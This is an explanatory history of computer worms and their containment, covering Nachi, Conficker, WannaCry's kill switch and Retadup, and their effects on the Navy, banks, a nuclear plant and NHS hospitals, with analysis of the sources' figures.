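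Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large free update released in 2004, blocked worms at two steps. Its firewall, on by default, kept scanning worms from reaching a vulnerable service. If a worm did reach one, memory protections could stop the exploit. One protection marked areas of memory as data, so that the processor would not run instructions an attacker had placed there. Another added a check that caught many buffer overflows before the program acted on the overwritten memory.

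Data from Microsoft's removal tool provide some evidence that the update worked. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported that the tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day. Of these removals, 79 per cent were from the original version of Windows XP and 21 per cent from Service Pack 1, with almost none from Service Pack 2. But Service Pack 2 included the patch for Blaster, so the figures can't show whether its firewall or memory protections would have stopped a worm that used a new flaw.

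Microsoft also claimed to have become faster at recovery. In eWeek's *Sasser*, a company official says recovery took 38 days with Blaster and five with Sasser, a similar worm of 2004. Sasser came out a few months before Service Pack 2, so any improvement was due to better preparation, including a removal tool that Microsoft produced quickly. The official did not define recovery, but he can't have meant that every machine was clean, since some still had Blaster two years later. One Microsoft manager told Naraine that many of the later removals were probably from machines that had been reinfected after their owners reinstalled Windows from the original disc and lost the patch.

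### Nachi, the worm that installed patches

On 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster, somebody released a worm that tried to repair the damage. Nachi, also called Welchia, broke into machines through the flaw Blaster had used or an older one in IIS, deleted Blaster if it was there, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) reports that it also crashed a Windows service on some machines and left a file-transfer server running on every machine it infected.

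The US Navy's antivirus software recognised Blaster and kept it out of the intranet that the Navy shared with the Marine Corps, but it did not recognise Nachi. IT World Canada reported that Nachi first affected the network at 3:05 pm on Monday 18 August, and that it reached only the unclassified part. Symantec, the antivirus supplier, had an update ready that night, but by then Nachi had infected thousands of machines. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services almost stopped on 50,000 PCs, on a network with about 97,000 users. The Navy kept the network running and had contained the worm by Wednesday morning.

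The Navy had spent a month testing the patch that Nachi was trying to install, and had planned to roll it out that same week. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said the Navy tested each patch thoroughly because earlier ones had caused problems, but he wished it had installed this one two days sooner. Nachi's author in effect overruled the decision to wait for thousands of machines, without knowing why their owners had made it.

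Weaver (2003), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, called the Navy's experience the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That seems right for counter-measures that spread by themselves. Nachi had to search for machines the way a hostile worm does, and its searching filled the network with traffic even where there was no Blaster to remove. A better-written version might have searched more slowly, but then it would have lagged behind Blaster. Nachi is much weaker evidence against automation in general, because an automatic update delivers the same patch without scanning or breaking in, the owner can refuse it, and the supplier can withdraw it if it is faulty.

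### Conficker's arrival

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw without waiting for its next monthly release, because attackers were already using the flaw and a worm could use it too. On Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003, the flaw let an attacker take control of a machine without logging in. Specialists saw it as the first such flaw in Windows for several years, which is some evidence that the work on code had helped.

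Conficker appeared 29 days later, on 21 November. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "lessons learned" report for the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes counts from a network telescope at SRI International. On the evening of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing the telescope, most of them carrying older malware. By nine the next morning, the count had risen to 115,000 an hour. The number of Conficker infections must therefore have doubled at least every three hours. Code Red's published doubling time was 37 minutes, but Conficker limited its network use so that owners would not notice it.

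The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, which would be 300 million if a billion were in use. Conficker infected an estimated 5 million to 15 million computers at its peak, or about 2 to 5 per cent of the unpatched machines. These figures are rough, but something must have protected most of the unpatched machines, most likely firewalls and home routers, because the first version of the worm could not get through them.

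Conficker spread quickly inside companies, where computers often accept connections from each other. The second version, released on 29 December, could also copy itself through USB drives and guess weak passwords on shared folders. Neither method used the flaw, so a patched machine behind a firewall could still catch the worm. Conficker infected computers in the British, French and German armed forces.

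### The daily list of domains

Conficker's author wanted to send the infected machines new code later. Earlier botnets had collected their instructions from a few fixed web domains, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day. All copies produced the same list, so the author could work out the next day's names, register one and wait for the machines to connect. To prevent this, defenders had to block all 250 names each day.

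Researchers reverse-engineered the method from the worm's compiled code and could then produce the lists of domains in advance. This let them register the names first and point them at a sinkhole, a server that receives and records the traffic from infected machines. They could not use the domains to make the worm delete itself, because its author had used encryption to stop anyone else from taking over the machines.

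Defenders had tried this before, in late 2008, when the security firm FireEye registered the domains used by Srizbi, a botnet that sent junk mail. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and Srizbi's operators regained control.

In January 2009 a few researchers were buying Conficker's domains one at a time. Late that month, Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran the .biz domain, for help. Neustar asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, to waive its fees, and ICANN agreed. At a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, registries, researchers and law enforcement officers formed what became the Conficker Working Group. The Chinese registry also agreed to block its share of the names. Microsoft announced the group on 12 February and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author.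 By then, the group's members had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

### How the author responded

Four days after the announcement, a version appeared that could receive updates without contacting a domain. The next version was a much larger rewrite. The table uses the working group's version names, which skip the letter D.

| Version | First seen | Ways of infecting new machines | Ways of receiving new code |
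|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | the Windows flaw | 250 domains a day under 5 endings such as .com |
| B | 29 December 2008 | also USB drives and weak passwords | 250 domains a day under 8 endings |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | as B | as B, or directly without a domain |
| C | late February 2009 | none, it arrived as an update | 50,000 domains a day under more than 100 endings, or other infected machines |
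| E | 7 April 2009 | the Windows flaw | other infected machines |

Version C would start using its longer list on 1 April. Most of the new endings belonged to individual countries, so the group had to win over about 110 national registries in less than three weeks. ICANN had never tried to coordinate them all in an emergency and had to use whatever contacts it could find. The great majority of registries cooperated. Some said they needed a court order to block a name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

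Each copy of C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. If it chose them at random, a single domain controlled by the worm's author would have reached only 1 per cent of the copies that day, and he would have needed about 100 domains to reach 63 per cent. With A and B, one unblocked name was enough to reach every machine that went through the list. The longer list was therefore much harder to block completely, but each unblocked name mattered less. Some members of the group suspected that the longer list was a decoy meant to exhaust them, and that the real danger was the ability of infected machines to pass code to each other.

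The group missed two of the domain names used by variants A and B, on 10 and 17 March, through human error. The worm's author used them to move more machines to variant C, and nearly a million eventually changed over. One member wrote to the others that they had lost the battle. Yet the group blocked all of the names on 1 April, and nothing happened, despite weeks of alarm in the press.

A week later the worm's author reached the machines infected with version C anyway, by having them pass version E to each other. Version E installed a program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that close to a million people bought the fake software, at $50 to $100 each. Only about a million addresses showed signs of version C that April, so most of the sales must have come from elsewhere. In 2011 police in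 several countries arrested people connected with the $72 million fraud.

### Containing and removing

Members of the working group regarded keeping the author out as their main success. They appear to have been right about the A and B machines, which were the large majority, since the Rendon Group knew of no missed names after those two in March. The claim doesn't hold for the C machines. The Rendon Group relied on interviews with 15 members, and core members reviewed its draft, so its account is probably generous to the working group. The Rendon Group acknowledges that the author may not have tried very hard, perhaps because the publicity had frightened him off. It also records complaints about the US government. Route Fifty (2011) quotes one participant who summarized the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

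The same members regarded their failure to clean the infected machines as their biggest failure. The group had limited the author's control over most of Conficker, but it had not stopped the worm from spreading or cleared it from every infected machine. In May 2009 the antivirus firm Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. Just over a hundred registries could block the domains, but removing the worm depended on the owners of millions of computers, most of whom did not know that anything was wrong.

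Conficker also attacked the means of repair that Microsoft had built up since 2002. Later versions switched off automatic updates and antivirus programs, blocked websites that offered removal tools, and deleted the restore points that let owners return Windows to an earlier state. Microsoft added Conficker to its removal tool on 11 January 2009, but the tool could not reach machines that no longer updated. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines caught the worm again after a restart, and wrote a program to make machines immune to it.

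A year after the outbreak, between 5 million and 13 million computers still had version A or B, and the number had levelled off. Version C had fallen from over a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. C probably declined because it could not infect new machines to replace those that people cleaned or threw away, as A and B did.

The containment therefore had no natural end. If the group stopped registering domains, the worm's author could regain control of millions of machines. Registries wanted to know how long they would have to keep paying staff for this work, and by the time of the Rendon Group's report, some national registries had said they would stop blocking Conficker C's domain names.

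### Six years of clean-up

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records to measure how quickly people removed the worm in 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. To limit double counting as addresses changed, they used the average number of addresses an hour. They fitted a logistic curve to the growth in each country and an exponential decline to what followed. If *H* is the number of infections at the peak, the number left *t* weeks later is

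*H* *e*^(−*γt*)

The median value of *γ* was 0.009, a fall of 37 per cent a year in the number of infected machines. At that rate, the number takes 77 weeks to halve and almost five years to fall to a tenth. It fell by about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Infections in the typical country did not peak until around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, though the attackers had long since abandoned them.

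Several governments and industry bodies had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with such centres cleaned up any faster. Only a handful of countries had one, and much of Germany's response to Conficker came before its centre opened in 2010, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect, though probably not a large one. The researchers suggest that some providers ignored Conficker because the working group had contained it well enough that it looked harmless. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

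Differences between countries in wealth and habits mattered more. At the peak, countries with high rates of software piracy had about 5.5 times as many infections per user of Windows XP or Vista as countries with low rates, other things being equal. Countries with less developed computing and internet access had about 2.2 times as many infections as countries with more developed access. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable Windows, although Microsoft says it supplies security fixes to them too. These figures are correlations, but they suggest that automatic updating did protect people who left it on.

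In many countries, the number of infected machines fell more slowly than the share of computers running XP or Vista. So some of the apparent clean-up may have been people replacing their computers, and owners of infected machines seem to have done this later than most.

Those machines were still open to other attackers. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's addresses with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15 per cent of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in Conficker's records over six weeks. Comparing the lists day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, gave 6 per cent. Both figures are high given that each botnet had infected only a small percentage of internet subscribers. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, still advises network operators to treat any Conficker infection as a sign that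 very old machines are running and that other intruders may be using them.

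## WannaCry and its kill switch, 2017

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. Its code contained a single domain name, which a researcher registered that afternoon for about ten dollars, according to Domain Incite. The domain turned out to be a kill switch, a condition in the malware's code that makes it stop, and most new copies of the worm then exited as soon as they started. Conficker's opponents had to block thousands of domain names to keep its author away from the infected machines.

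WannaCry got into machines with EternalBlue, an exploit that allegedly came from the US National Security Agency. EternalBlue attacked SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a local network. According to Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry*, the flaws it exploited were in a version of SMB from the early 1990s. Windows had used a newer version by default since 2006 but kept the old one so older software would still work.

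Microsoft released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited on 14 March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April, and Fox-IT's *Massive outbreak of ransomware variant infects large amounts of computers* (2017) identified it in the worm on the first day of the outbreak. Owners had 59 days to install the patch before the outbreak, about twice as long as before Conficker.

More than 97 per cent of the early detections of WannaCry were on Windows 7, which still received updates, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 report for the security firm Sophos. Many people had blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. *WannaCry* (2017), a report by the security firm Kryptos Logic from two weeks after the outbreak, describes tests in which the worm attacked machines over a network. The XP machines either crashed or were unaffected, and a Windows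 7 machine was infected after several attempts.

### The check at start-up

An infected machine tried to connect to other machines on its own network and at random internet addresses. When it found a vulnerable one, it used EternalBlue to install a back door called DoublePulsar, then used the back door to run a copy of the worm. The exploit was unreliable, so the worm tried each address up to five times.

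*WannaCry* (December 2017), Kryptos Logic's end-of-year review, reports that the new copy next requested a web page from a domain whose name was 41 apparently random characters. If a server answered, the program exited. Otherwise, it installed itself as a service, which Windows starts automatically, and began looking for more victims. It also unpacked an archive containing the ransomware, which encrypted the owner's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, or $600 after 72 hours. The service spread the worm for 24 hours, then stopped until the machine restarted, when it repeated the web request.

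WannaCry checked the kill-switch domain before encrypting files or spreading, so a machine infected after the domain went live neither lost files nor infected others. Machines already spreading the worm could continue for up to a day, but the copies they sent out exited at once. With the domain live, the outbreak could grow only where copies could not reach it.

### What Hutchins knew

Marcus Hutchins, who worked for Kryptos Logic and blogged as MalwareTech, published his account the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). Requests for the kill-switch domain had begun at about 9 am British time. Hutchins, who was on holiday, came back from lunch at about 2:30 pm to find reports of infected hospital systems all over the country. He got a sample of the worm from another researcher, ran it on a test machine, saw it request the unregistered domain, and registered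 it. Salim Neino, the firm's chief executive, told Congress that Hutchins registered the domain at about 3 pm, some six hours into the outbreak (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, 2017).

Hutchins did not know that registering the domain would stop the worm. In the previous year he had registered several thousand domains that malware used to receive commands, and had pointed each one at a sinkhole so that he could count the victims and help warn them. He expected to do the same with WannaCry.

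Seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at another firm asked Hutchins for his sample and could not get it to do anything. Hutchins was too busy to find out why, because his sinkhole was close to its maximum load. At 6:23 pm he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other domains. Five minutes later the colleague mistakenly reported that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at Proofpoint, had just posted that registering it prevented the encryption. Hutchins ran the sample again and nothing happened. He then blocked the domain on his test machine, and the worm encrypted the machine's files. This confirmed Huss's conclusion, more than three hours after Hutchins had registered the domain.

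Neino told Congress that the team had recognised the check as a likely anti-detection mechanism before registering the domain. Hutchins's account is more credible because he wrote it within a day and it makes him look less clever. Kryptos Logic also objected to calling the episode an accident. The objection has some merit, since registering unknown malware domains was routine and somebody was likely to try this one soon, though nobody could have counted on the result.

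### Why the check was there

MalwareTech and Mackenzie both thought the check was more likely a clumsy attempt to hide from researchers than a way for WannaCry's author to call off the attack. Researchers run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request to simulate an internet connection. If a domain that nobody owned answered, the program was probably in a sandbox and could exit before researchers saw what it did.

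The domain name fits either explanation. Hunt, in *Everything you need to know about the WannaCrypt ransomware*, relays an observation that it consists mostly of keys from the top row of a keyboard, as if somebody had typed it at random. The sandbox theory has a precedent in Necurs, a trojan that requested five random domains and exited if all of them led to the same address. Registering one name could not have disabled Necurs. WannaCry's author seems to have had the same idea and carried it out badly, but this is a guess about motive.

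An expert quoted in IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* said the worm author's biggest mistake was not owning the domain. This holds under both explanations, because the author could have registered the name and connected it to no server, which would have kept the worm running and prevented defenders from registering it. The same expert thought that simple protection of the code would have delayed researchers by at least a day. That is less convincing, because Hutchins found the domain by watching the worm's traffic and registered it before anyone on his team had examined the code.

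### How the switch could fail

The kill switch did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*, warned that the switch would "not remediate infections that have already occurred".

The kill switch also depended on each machine's route to the internet. Many companies send web traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that can inspect and filter it. WannaCry ignored proxy settings and tried to connect to the kill-switch domain directly, so on a network that allowed only proxy traffic, the request failed and the worm went ahead. The request also failed on machines with no internet connection and on networks whose operators had blocked the domain because it was associated with malware. The SANS Internet Storm Center told administrators not to block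 the domain and, if their machines could not reach it directly, to redirect requests for it to a web server of their own.

Everyone else relied on servers run by one firm, Kryptos Logic, to keep the kill switch working. Somebody used a Mirai botnet to flood those servers with traffic, and other floods followed over the weekend. If the servers had gone down, new copies of the worm would have started encrypting and spreading again, and infected machines that restarted would have resumed spreading it. Kryptos Logic kept the domain reachable, and Amazon and Cloudflare later offered free help.

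### Edited versions

Hutchins had warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Suiche's *WannaCry* (2017) reported that a version with two letters of the domain changed appeared on Sunday 14 May. Matthieu Suiche, a security researcher, found the new name in under a minute and registered it, and about 10,000 machines in 76 countries soon contacted it. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the firm had registered a third domain, which was receiving about one connection a second. Kryptos Logic thought somebody with basic skills had edited the original program, and wondered why anyone would replace the switch instead of deleting it.

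Somebody deleted the kill-switch check from another WannaCry file, which surfaced on 14 May. That file's ransomware archive was corrupt, so the worm could spread but could not encrypt anything. Suiche expected the attackers to fix the archive.

Between October and December 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to install WannaCry on its customers' machines. The attempts involved 12,481 different files, and the original file appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for almost 98 per cent of the detections. All of them bypassed the kill switch and had a corrupt archive. One of them, from 14 May 2017, accounted for 29 per cent of the detections.

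Mackenzie argues that these versions spread freely without the switch and escaped notice because they damaged no files. Without encrypted files to force a response, an owner may never check for an infection. This explains why the harmless versions lasted, but not why nobody widely released a version with the check removed and the archive intact, which would have required no more skill. Defenders could not have prevented such a release, so its absence seems to have been luck.

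Mackenzie also thought the original version skipped machines that already had WannaCry, so the broken versions acted a little like a vaccine. But Kryptos Logic read the code and found that the worm attacked vulnerable machines whether or not they were already infected.

### TSMC, August 2018

A version of WannaCry that encrypted nothing could still be expensive. On 3 August 2018, staff at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC installed a new production tool that carried a variant of the worm. The Liberty Times reports that they connected the tool to the company's private network without first scanning it in isolation, and the worm spread to tools in other plants. According to ZDNet's *TSMC says variant of WannaCry virus brought down its plants*, the infected systems ran unpatched Windows 7 and kept restarting. Carrier Management (2018) reported that, according to the chief executive, the variant had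 not demanded a ransom. This is consistent with the versions that had a corrupt archive.

TSMC had about 80 per cent of the affected tools working by the afternoon of 5 August and the rest by the next day (TSMC 2018). It said that the outbreak had not damaged or exposed any data, and it expected to make up the delayed shipments in the last quarter of the year. In its annual report, TSMC nevertheless recorded a loss of $85 million and acknowledged that its firewalls had failed to stop the worm from spreading. A patch for the flaw that the worm exploited had been available for almost 17 months.

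### Which files could be decrypted

Restarting a machine had removed Code Red and Slammer, but restarting one infected with WannaCry destroyed the best chance an owner without a backup had of decrypting the files.

Decryption needed a private key, which the ransomware had calculated on the victim's machine from two large prime numbers. It used standard Windows functions, which on older versions of Windows freed the memory holding the primes without erasing them. Adrien Guinet of the French security firm Quarkslab wrote wannakey, a program that searched the memory for the primes and recalculated the key. He explained in Pindrop's *Tool Released to Recover Private Key for WannaCry* (2017) that the ransomware had used the functions properly, and that Windows 10 did erase the primes. Benjamin Delpy, another researcher, then wrote wanakiwi, which found the key by the same method and also decrypted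 the files. Suiche reported that it worked on 32-bit versions of Windows XP, Windows 7 and Windows Server 2003.

The method works only if the owner has not restarted the machine since the infection, according to bit-tech's *Wanakiwi tool decrypts WannaCry files across all Windows versions* (2017). It also fails if somebody has ended the process that generated the key, according to the documentation for *Wanakiwi*. Even on a machine left alone, other programs could overwrite the released memory at any time. Guinet's tool appeared six days after the outbreak. By then many owners had presumably switched off or restarted their machines, so the two programs probably helped few people.

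Mackenzie wrote in 2019 that the attackers neither monitored ransom payments nor supplied a decryption tool, and that backups were the only hope. WannaCry in effect destroyed the files of any owner who had no backup and no key left in memory.

### How much the switch prevented

Most estimates of what would have happened without the kill switch come from Kryptos Logic, which had the sinkhole's records but also stood to benefit if its work seemed important. Because the worm made one request each time it started, the firm used the number of requests from each internet address to estimate how many infected machines shared that address, allowing for one to three restarts a day. In two weeks it counted about 727,000 addresses and estimated that the switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections.

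The 16 million figure counts some computers more than once. The firm estimated that the worm had reached only 2 to 3 million machines without disrupting them. When the switch stopped a copy of the worm, the machine remained unpatched, and the worm could break in again an hour later. Without the switch, the ransomware would have encrypted that machine's files once.

In June, Neino told Congress that the switch had blocked 60 million attempts in a month and spared at least 10 to 15 million separate machines, or one for every four to six attempts. At that ratio, a hospital he mentioned, which had 275,000 attempts in two days, would have had about 46,000 to 69,000 vulnerable computers, which seems far too many. He also said that 1 to 2 million machines were hit before the switch worked, much more than the "few hundred thousand" his firm had given in May and the 200,000 that most reports used.

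Later counts of requests are even harder to interpret. The firm had recorded about 900 million requests by December 2017, and Mackenzie quotes one of its researchers as saying that the switch prevented about 60 million "ransomware detonations" in June 2019. But many of the edited versions still contacted the original domain and ran regardless of the response. Their requests would look like infections that the switch had stopped, although it had not stopped them and they had no working ransomware.

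Other errors make the sinkhole's count understate how far WannaCry would have spread without the kill switch. The sinkhole could not detect copies behind proxies, and the copies it stopped never infected anyone else. But people would probably have patched and disconnected faster if they had seen their files being encrypted.

In December, Kryptos Logic thought the damage could easily have reached tens of billions of dollars. It cited at least 250 organisations, each worth over $1 billion, that had made more than 1,000 requests. It also cited losses from NotPetya, a destructive attack in June 2017, of at least $300 million at FedEx and $200 million to $300 million at Maersk, but it did not show how it combined these figures. If the 250 organisations had lost an average of $100 million, the total would be $25 billion. With an average of $10 million, it would be $2.5 billion. FedEx and Maersk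 were among the worst victims of a different attack, so their losses are a poor guide to the average. A cost in the billions seems likely, and tens of billions is possible but poorly supported.

### Retadup's removal and return

WannaCry's domain could make the worm exit but could not remove it from a machine. French police removed another worm, Retadup, remotely in 2019. Retadup spread by putting shortcuts that looked like ordinary folders on USB sticks and other drives, so somebody had to click on one. It had infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, and usually used them to mine cryptocurrency for its creators.

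Gen Digital's *Putting an end to Retadup* (2019), an account by researchers at the antivirus firm Avast, explains that infected machines regularly contacted a server for commands. The researchers found a flaw in how the worm handled replies, which let whoever controlled the server make the worm delete itself without running new code on the victim's machine. Most of the servers were in France, so in March Avast took the idea to the French Gendarmerie, which presented it to a prosecutor.

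The investigators had to work secretly because Retadup's creators might have sent ransomware to every infected machine for a last profit if they had learned of the plan. In July the Gendarmerie received permission and replaced the server with one that Avast had prepared, while the FBI took down the US parts of the system, as Dark Reading's *AV vendor French gendarmerie take down a transnational worm* reports. By late August the new server had removed more than 850,000 infections. The owners did not have to do anything, and more than 85 per cent of them had no security software beyond what came with Windows, according to SecurityWeek.

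The server could clean only machines that contacted it. Copies of Retadup survived on USB sticks and on computers without internet access, according to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026). In 2024 somebody re-registered the worm's old domains, and the surviving copies began to receive commands. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that the revived servers first distributed SmokeLoader and then, from early 2025, CoffeeLoader, both of which install other malware. Nobody has established whether the new operator is the original author.

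The return seems small so far. Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 attacks between January and September 2026, mainly in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. The Hacker News reports this figure as 15,000 systems, but CNews, which got it from Kaspersky, reports it as attempts, and one infected USB stick can cause many attempts. The figure excludes computers without Kaspersky's software. Keeping Retadup's domains registered would have prevented the new operator from using this route, and WannaCry's domain also needs to stay registered for as long as the original worm survives on unpatched machines.

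## Hospitals, emergency calls and power plants, 2003 to 2017

Slammer had no payload and infected only database software, but on Saturday 25 January 2003 it disrupted services that few people thought depended on the internet. Bank of America said that most of its 13,000 cash machines could not process transactions for part of the day, according to Vumetric's *Internet Worm Hits Airline, Banks* (2003). Continental Airlines delayed and cancelled flights because the worm overwhelmed its online ticketing system and check-in kiosks. Dispatchers at a 911 centre outside Seattle, which served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments, worked with pencil and paper for hours, according to CBS News' *Internet Worm Keeps Striking*.

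The cash machine failures were the biggest surprise, because banks ran the machines on private networks. Howard Schmidt, a White House adviser on computer security, said early reports suggested that these networks overlapped with parts of the public internet. eWeek reported that Slammer had infected computers that controlled Bank of America's cash machines. The two accounts imply different repairs. If the worm had only filled links shared with the internet, service would have returned once operators filtered its packets, but the bank had to clean and patch any infected computers itself.

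The congestion had almost cleared by Monday, but the mortgage lender Countrywide kept its website closed for most of that day while it repaired and checked its computers. Marcus Sachs, a White House official, told eWeek that Slammer had done no lasting damage to infrastructure. This is plausible for the machines, since the worm altered no files. The effect on people who called 911 that Saturday is less certain, because CBS News does not report response times or what happened to the callers.

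### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

Slammer also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) says the plant's network slowed during the morning. By 4:50 pm the plant had lost its Safety Parameter Display System, which was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 pm it had also lost the plant process computer, for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Operators use both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, according to CBS News.

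The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of its vessel. The display had an analog backup, which the worm did not affect, according to OODA Loop (2003). The systems that control and protect the plant also kept working. The commission acknowledged that the losses had burdened the operators but did not consider the event significant. That judgment seems right for a reactor that was not running. During an accident at a working plant, operators would still have had readings from the backup, but they would have been without two of the systems meant to help them follow what was happening.

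Slammer had been on the internet for about 16 hours when the display failed, and many networks had been filtering it for most of that time. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a firewall that blocked the port the worm used. But the worm came in through the infected server of a consultant who had a direct line into the corporate network behind the firewall. From there it reached the plant's network, which was linked to the corporate one.

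Staff cleaned the server simply by disconnecting it, installing the patch and reconnecting it. The plant's computer engineers had not known that the patch existed. The commission had also warned plants in February 2002 about outside connections that bypass security, but FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the warning without telling the engineers. After the infection, the company put a firewall between the plant and the corporate network and required staff to document every outside connection. The commission suggested that other plants consider similar precautions but did not require any action.

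### Blaster and the blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy was also one of the companies closest to the causes of the blackout that spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. Blaster had appeared three days earlier, so it was natural to suspect it. An industry review found that Slammer had already blocked commands used to operate some electric utilities that January, though it caused no power cuts.

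The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* found no evidence that Blaster contributed to the outage, or that any worm or virus then circulating had affected the generation and delivery systems of the companies directly involved. The investigators relied on interviews, telephone transcripts, intelligence reports and a study of whether Blaster's activity correlated with the outage. They decided they did not need to examine the logs of routers, firewalls and intrusion detectors.

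They could therefore have missed an infection that slowed a few computers. They found weak security at some of the companies, including poor patching, but they could explain the blackout by a series of human and software failures that had no malicious cause. Blaster probably played no important part, though without the logs it is hard to rule out a minor one.

### WannaCry in the NHS

WannaCry harmed hospitals more directly than Slammer had, because it made their own computers unusable. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018) found that the attack of 12 May 2017 affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that provide hospital, ambulance and mental health care in England's National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices and eight other organisations.

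Thirty-four of the 80 trusts were infected and lost the use of some devices. The National Audit Office reported 37 in the first version of its report, in October 2017, because NHS England had misclassified three trusts.

The other 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time. Some had disconnected from N3, the broadband network that linked NHS sites. Others could not get patient records or test results because an infected trust had shut down systems they shared. Some of the 46 did have a few infected devices but did not report them to NHS England.

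Trusts began reporting problems late that morning. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and took charge of the response at 6:45 pm. Marcus Hutchins registered the kill-switch domain that afternoon, but researchers did not establish until the evening that it stopped the encryption. Until then trusts had no reason to think the danger was passing, so switching machines off was a reasonable precaution. Cutting a site off from the internet while its computers kept running was riskier, because WannaCry encrypted files when it could not reach the domain. It is unclear whether this happened at any trust.

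As in 1988, disconnecting from the network also blocked instructions. Many trusts could not receive email from the national bodies, so officials telephoned chief executives, and hospital staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

Infected trusts could not open some patient records or send test results to GPs. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 per cent of the NHS total, and staff disconnected other scanners to protect them. NHS England recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May. That count left out follow-up appointments, so officials estimated a total of about 19,500 from the normal ratio of follow-ups to first appointments. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

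Five hospitals, in London, Essex, Hertfordshire, Hampshire and Cumbria, diverted patients from their accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By 16 May only two were still diverting patients, and NHS England ended the incident on 19 May. It never counted the diverted patients or the cancelled GP appointments.

Officials told the National Audit Office that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom. Trusts returned their systems to an earlier state, restored data and typed in what staff had written on paper. They reported no harm to patients and no stolen or compromised data. This suggests the backups mostly worked, but nobody published a count of files trusts could not restore.

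### Lost activity and its cost

In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (2019), Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues used national hospital records from April to June 2017 to measure how much care the outbreak displaced. They calculated how activity at the 34 infected trusts changed in the week from 12 May, then subtracted the change at 167 other trusts to remove any nationwide effects that week. They also adjusted for weekdays, bank holidays and lasting differences between hospitals.

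| | Change per infected trust per day | Total for the week | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 4.8 fewer (4 per cent) | 1,100 fewer | £2.1 million |
| Planned admissions | 10.9 fewer (9 per cent) | 2,200 fewer | £1.9 million |
| A&E attendances | 19.4 fewer (6 per cent) | 3,800 fewer | £0.6 million |
| Outpatient cancellations | 59.7 more (50 per cent) | 13,500 more | £1.3 million |

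Almost all of the fall in planned admissions was in day cases, where the patient goes home the same day. Across all trusts, total activity did not change significantly.

Two problems bias the comparison in opposite directions. Of the 167 other trusts, 36 were also disrupted, which lowers the estimated effect. Neighbouring hospitals took in patients whom infected hospitals had turned away, which raises it.

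The total of £5.9 million, give or take about £2.3 million, values the lost activity at standard NHS prices and leaves out GP practices and repairs. Barts Health, the London trust that ran one of the five hospitals, put its own loss at £4.8 million, including the cost of experts hired to help with recovery. The Department of Health and Social Care estimated that the NHS, including GP practices, lost £19 million of output and spent another £73 million recovering data and restoring systems. The department based its output figure on an assumption that WannaCry had disrupted 1 per cent of NHS care, so it is less reliable than a measurement. But if the repair figure is roughly right, restoring the computers cost several times as much as the lost hospital care was worth.

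### What the death figures could miss

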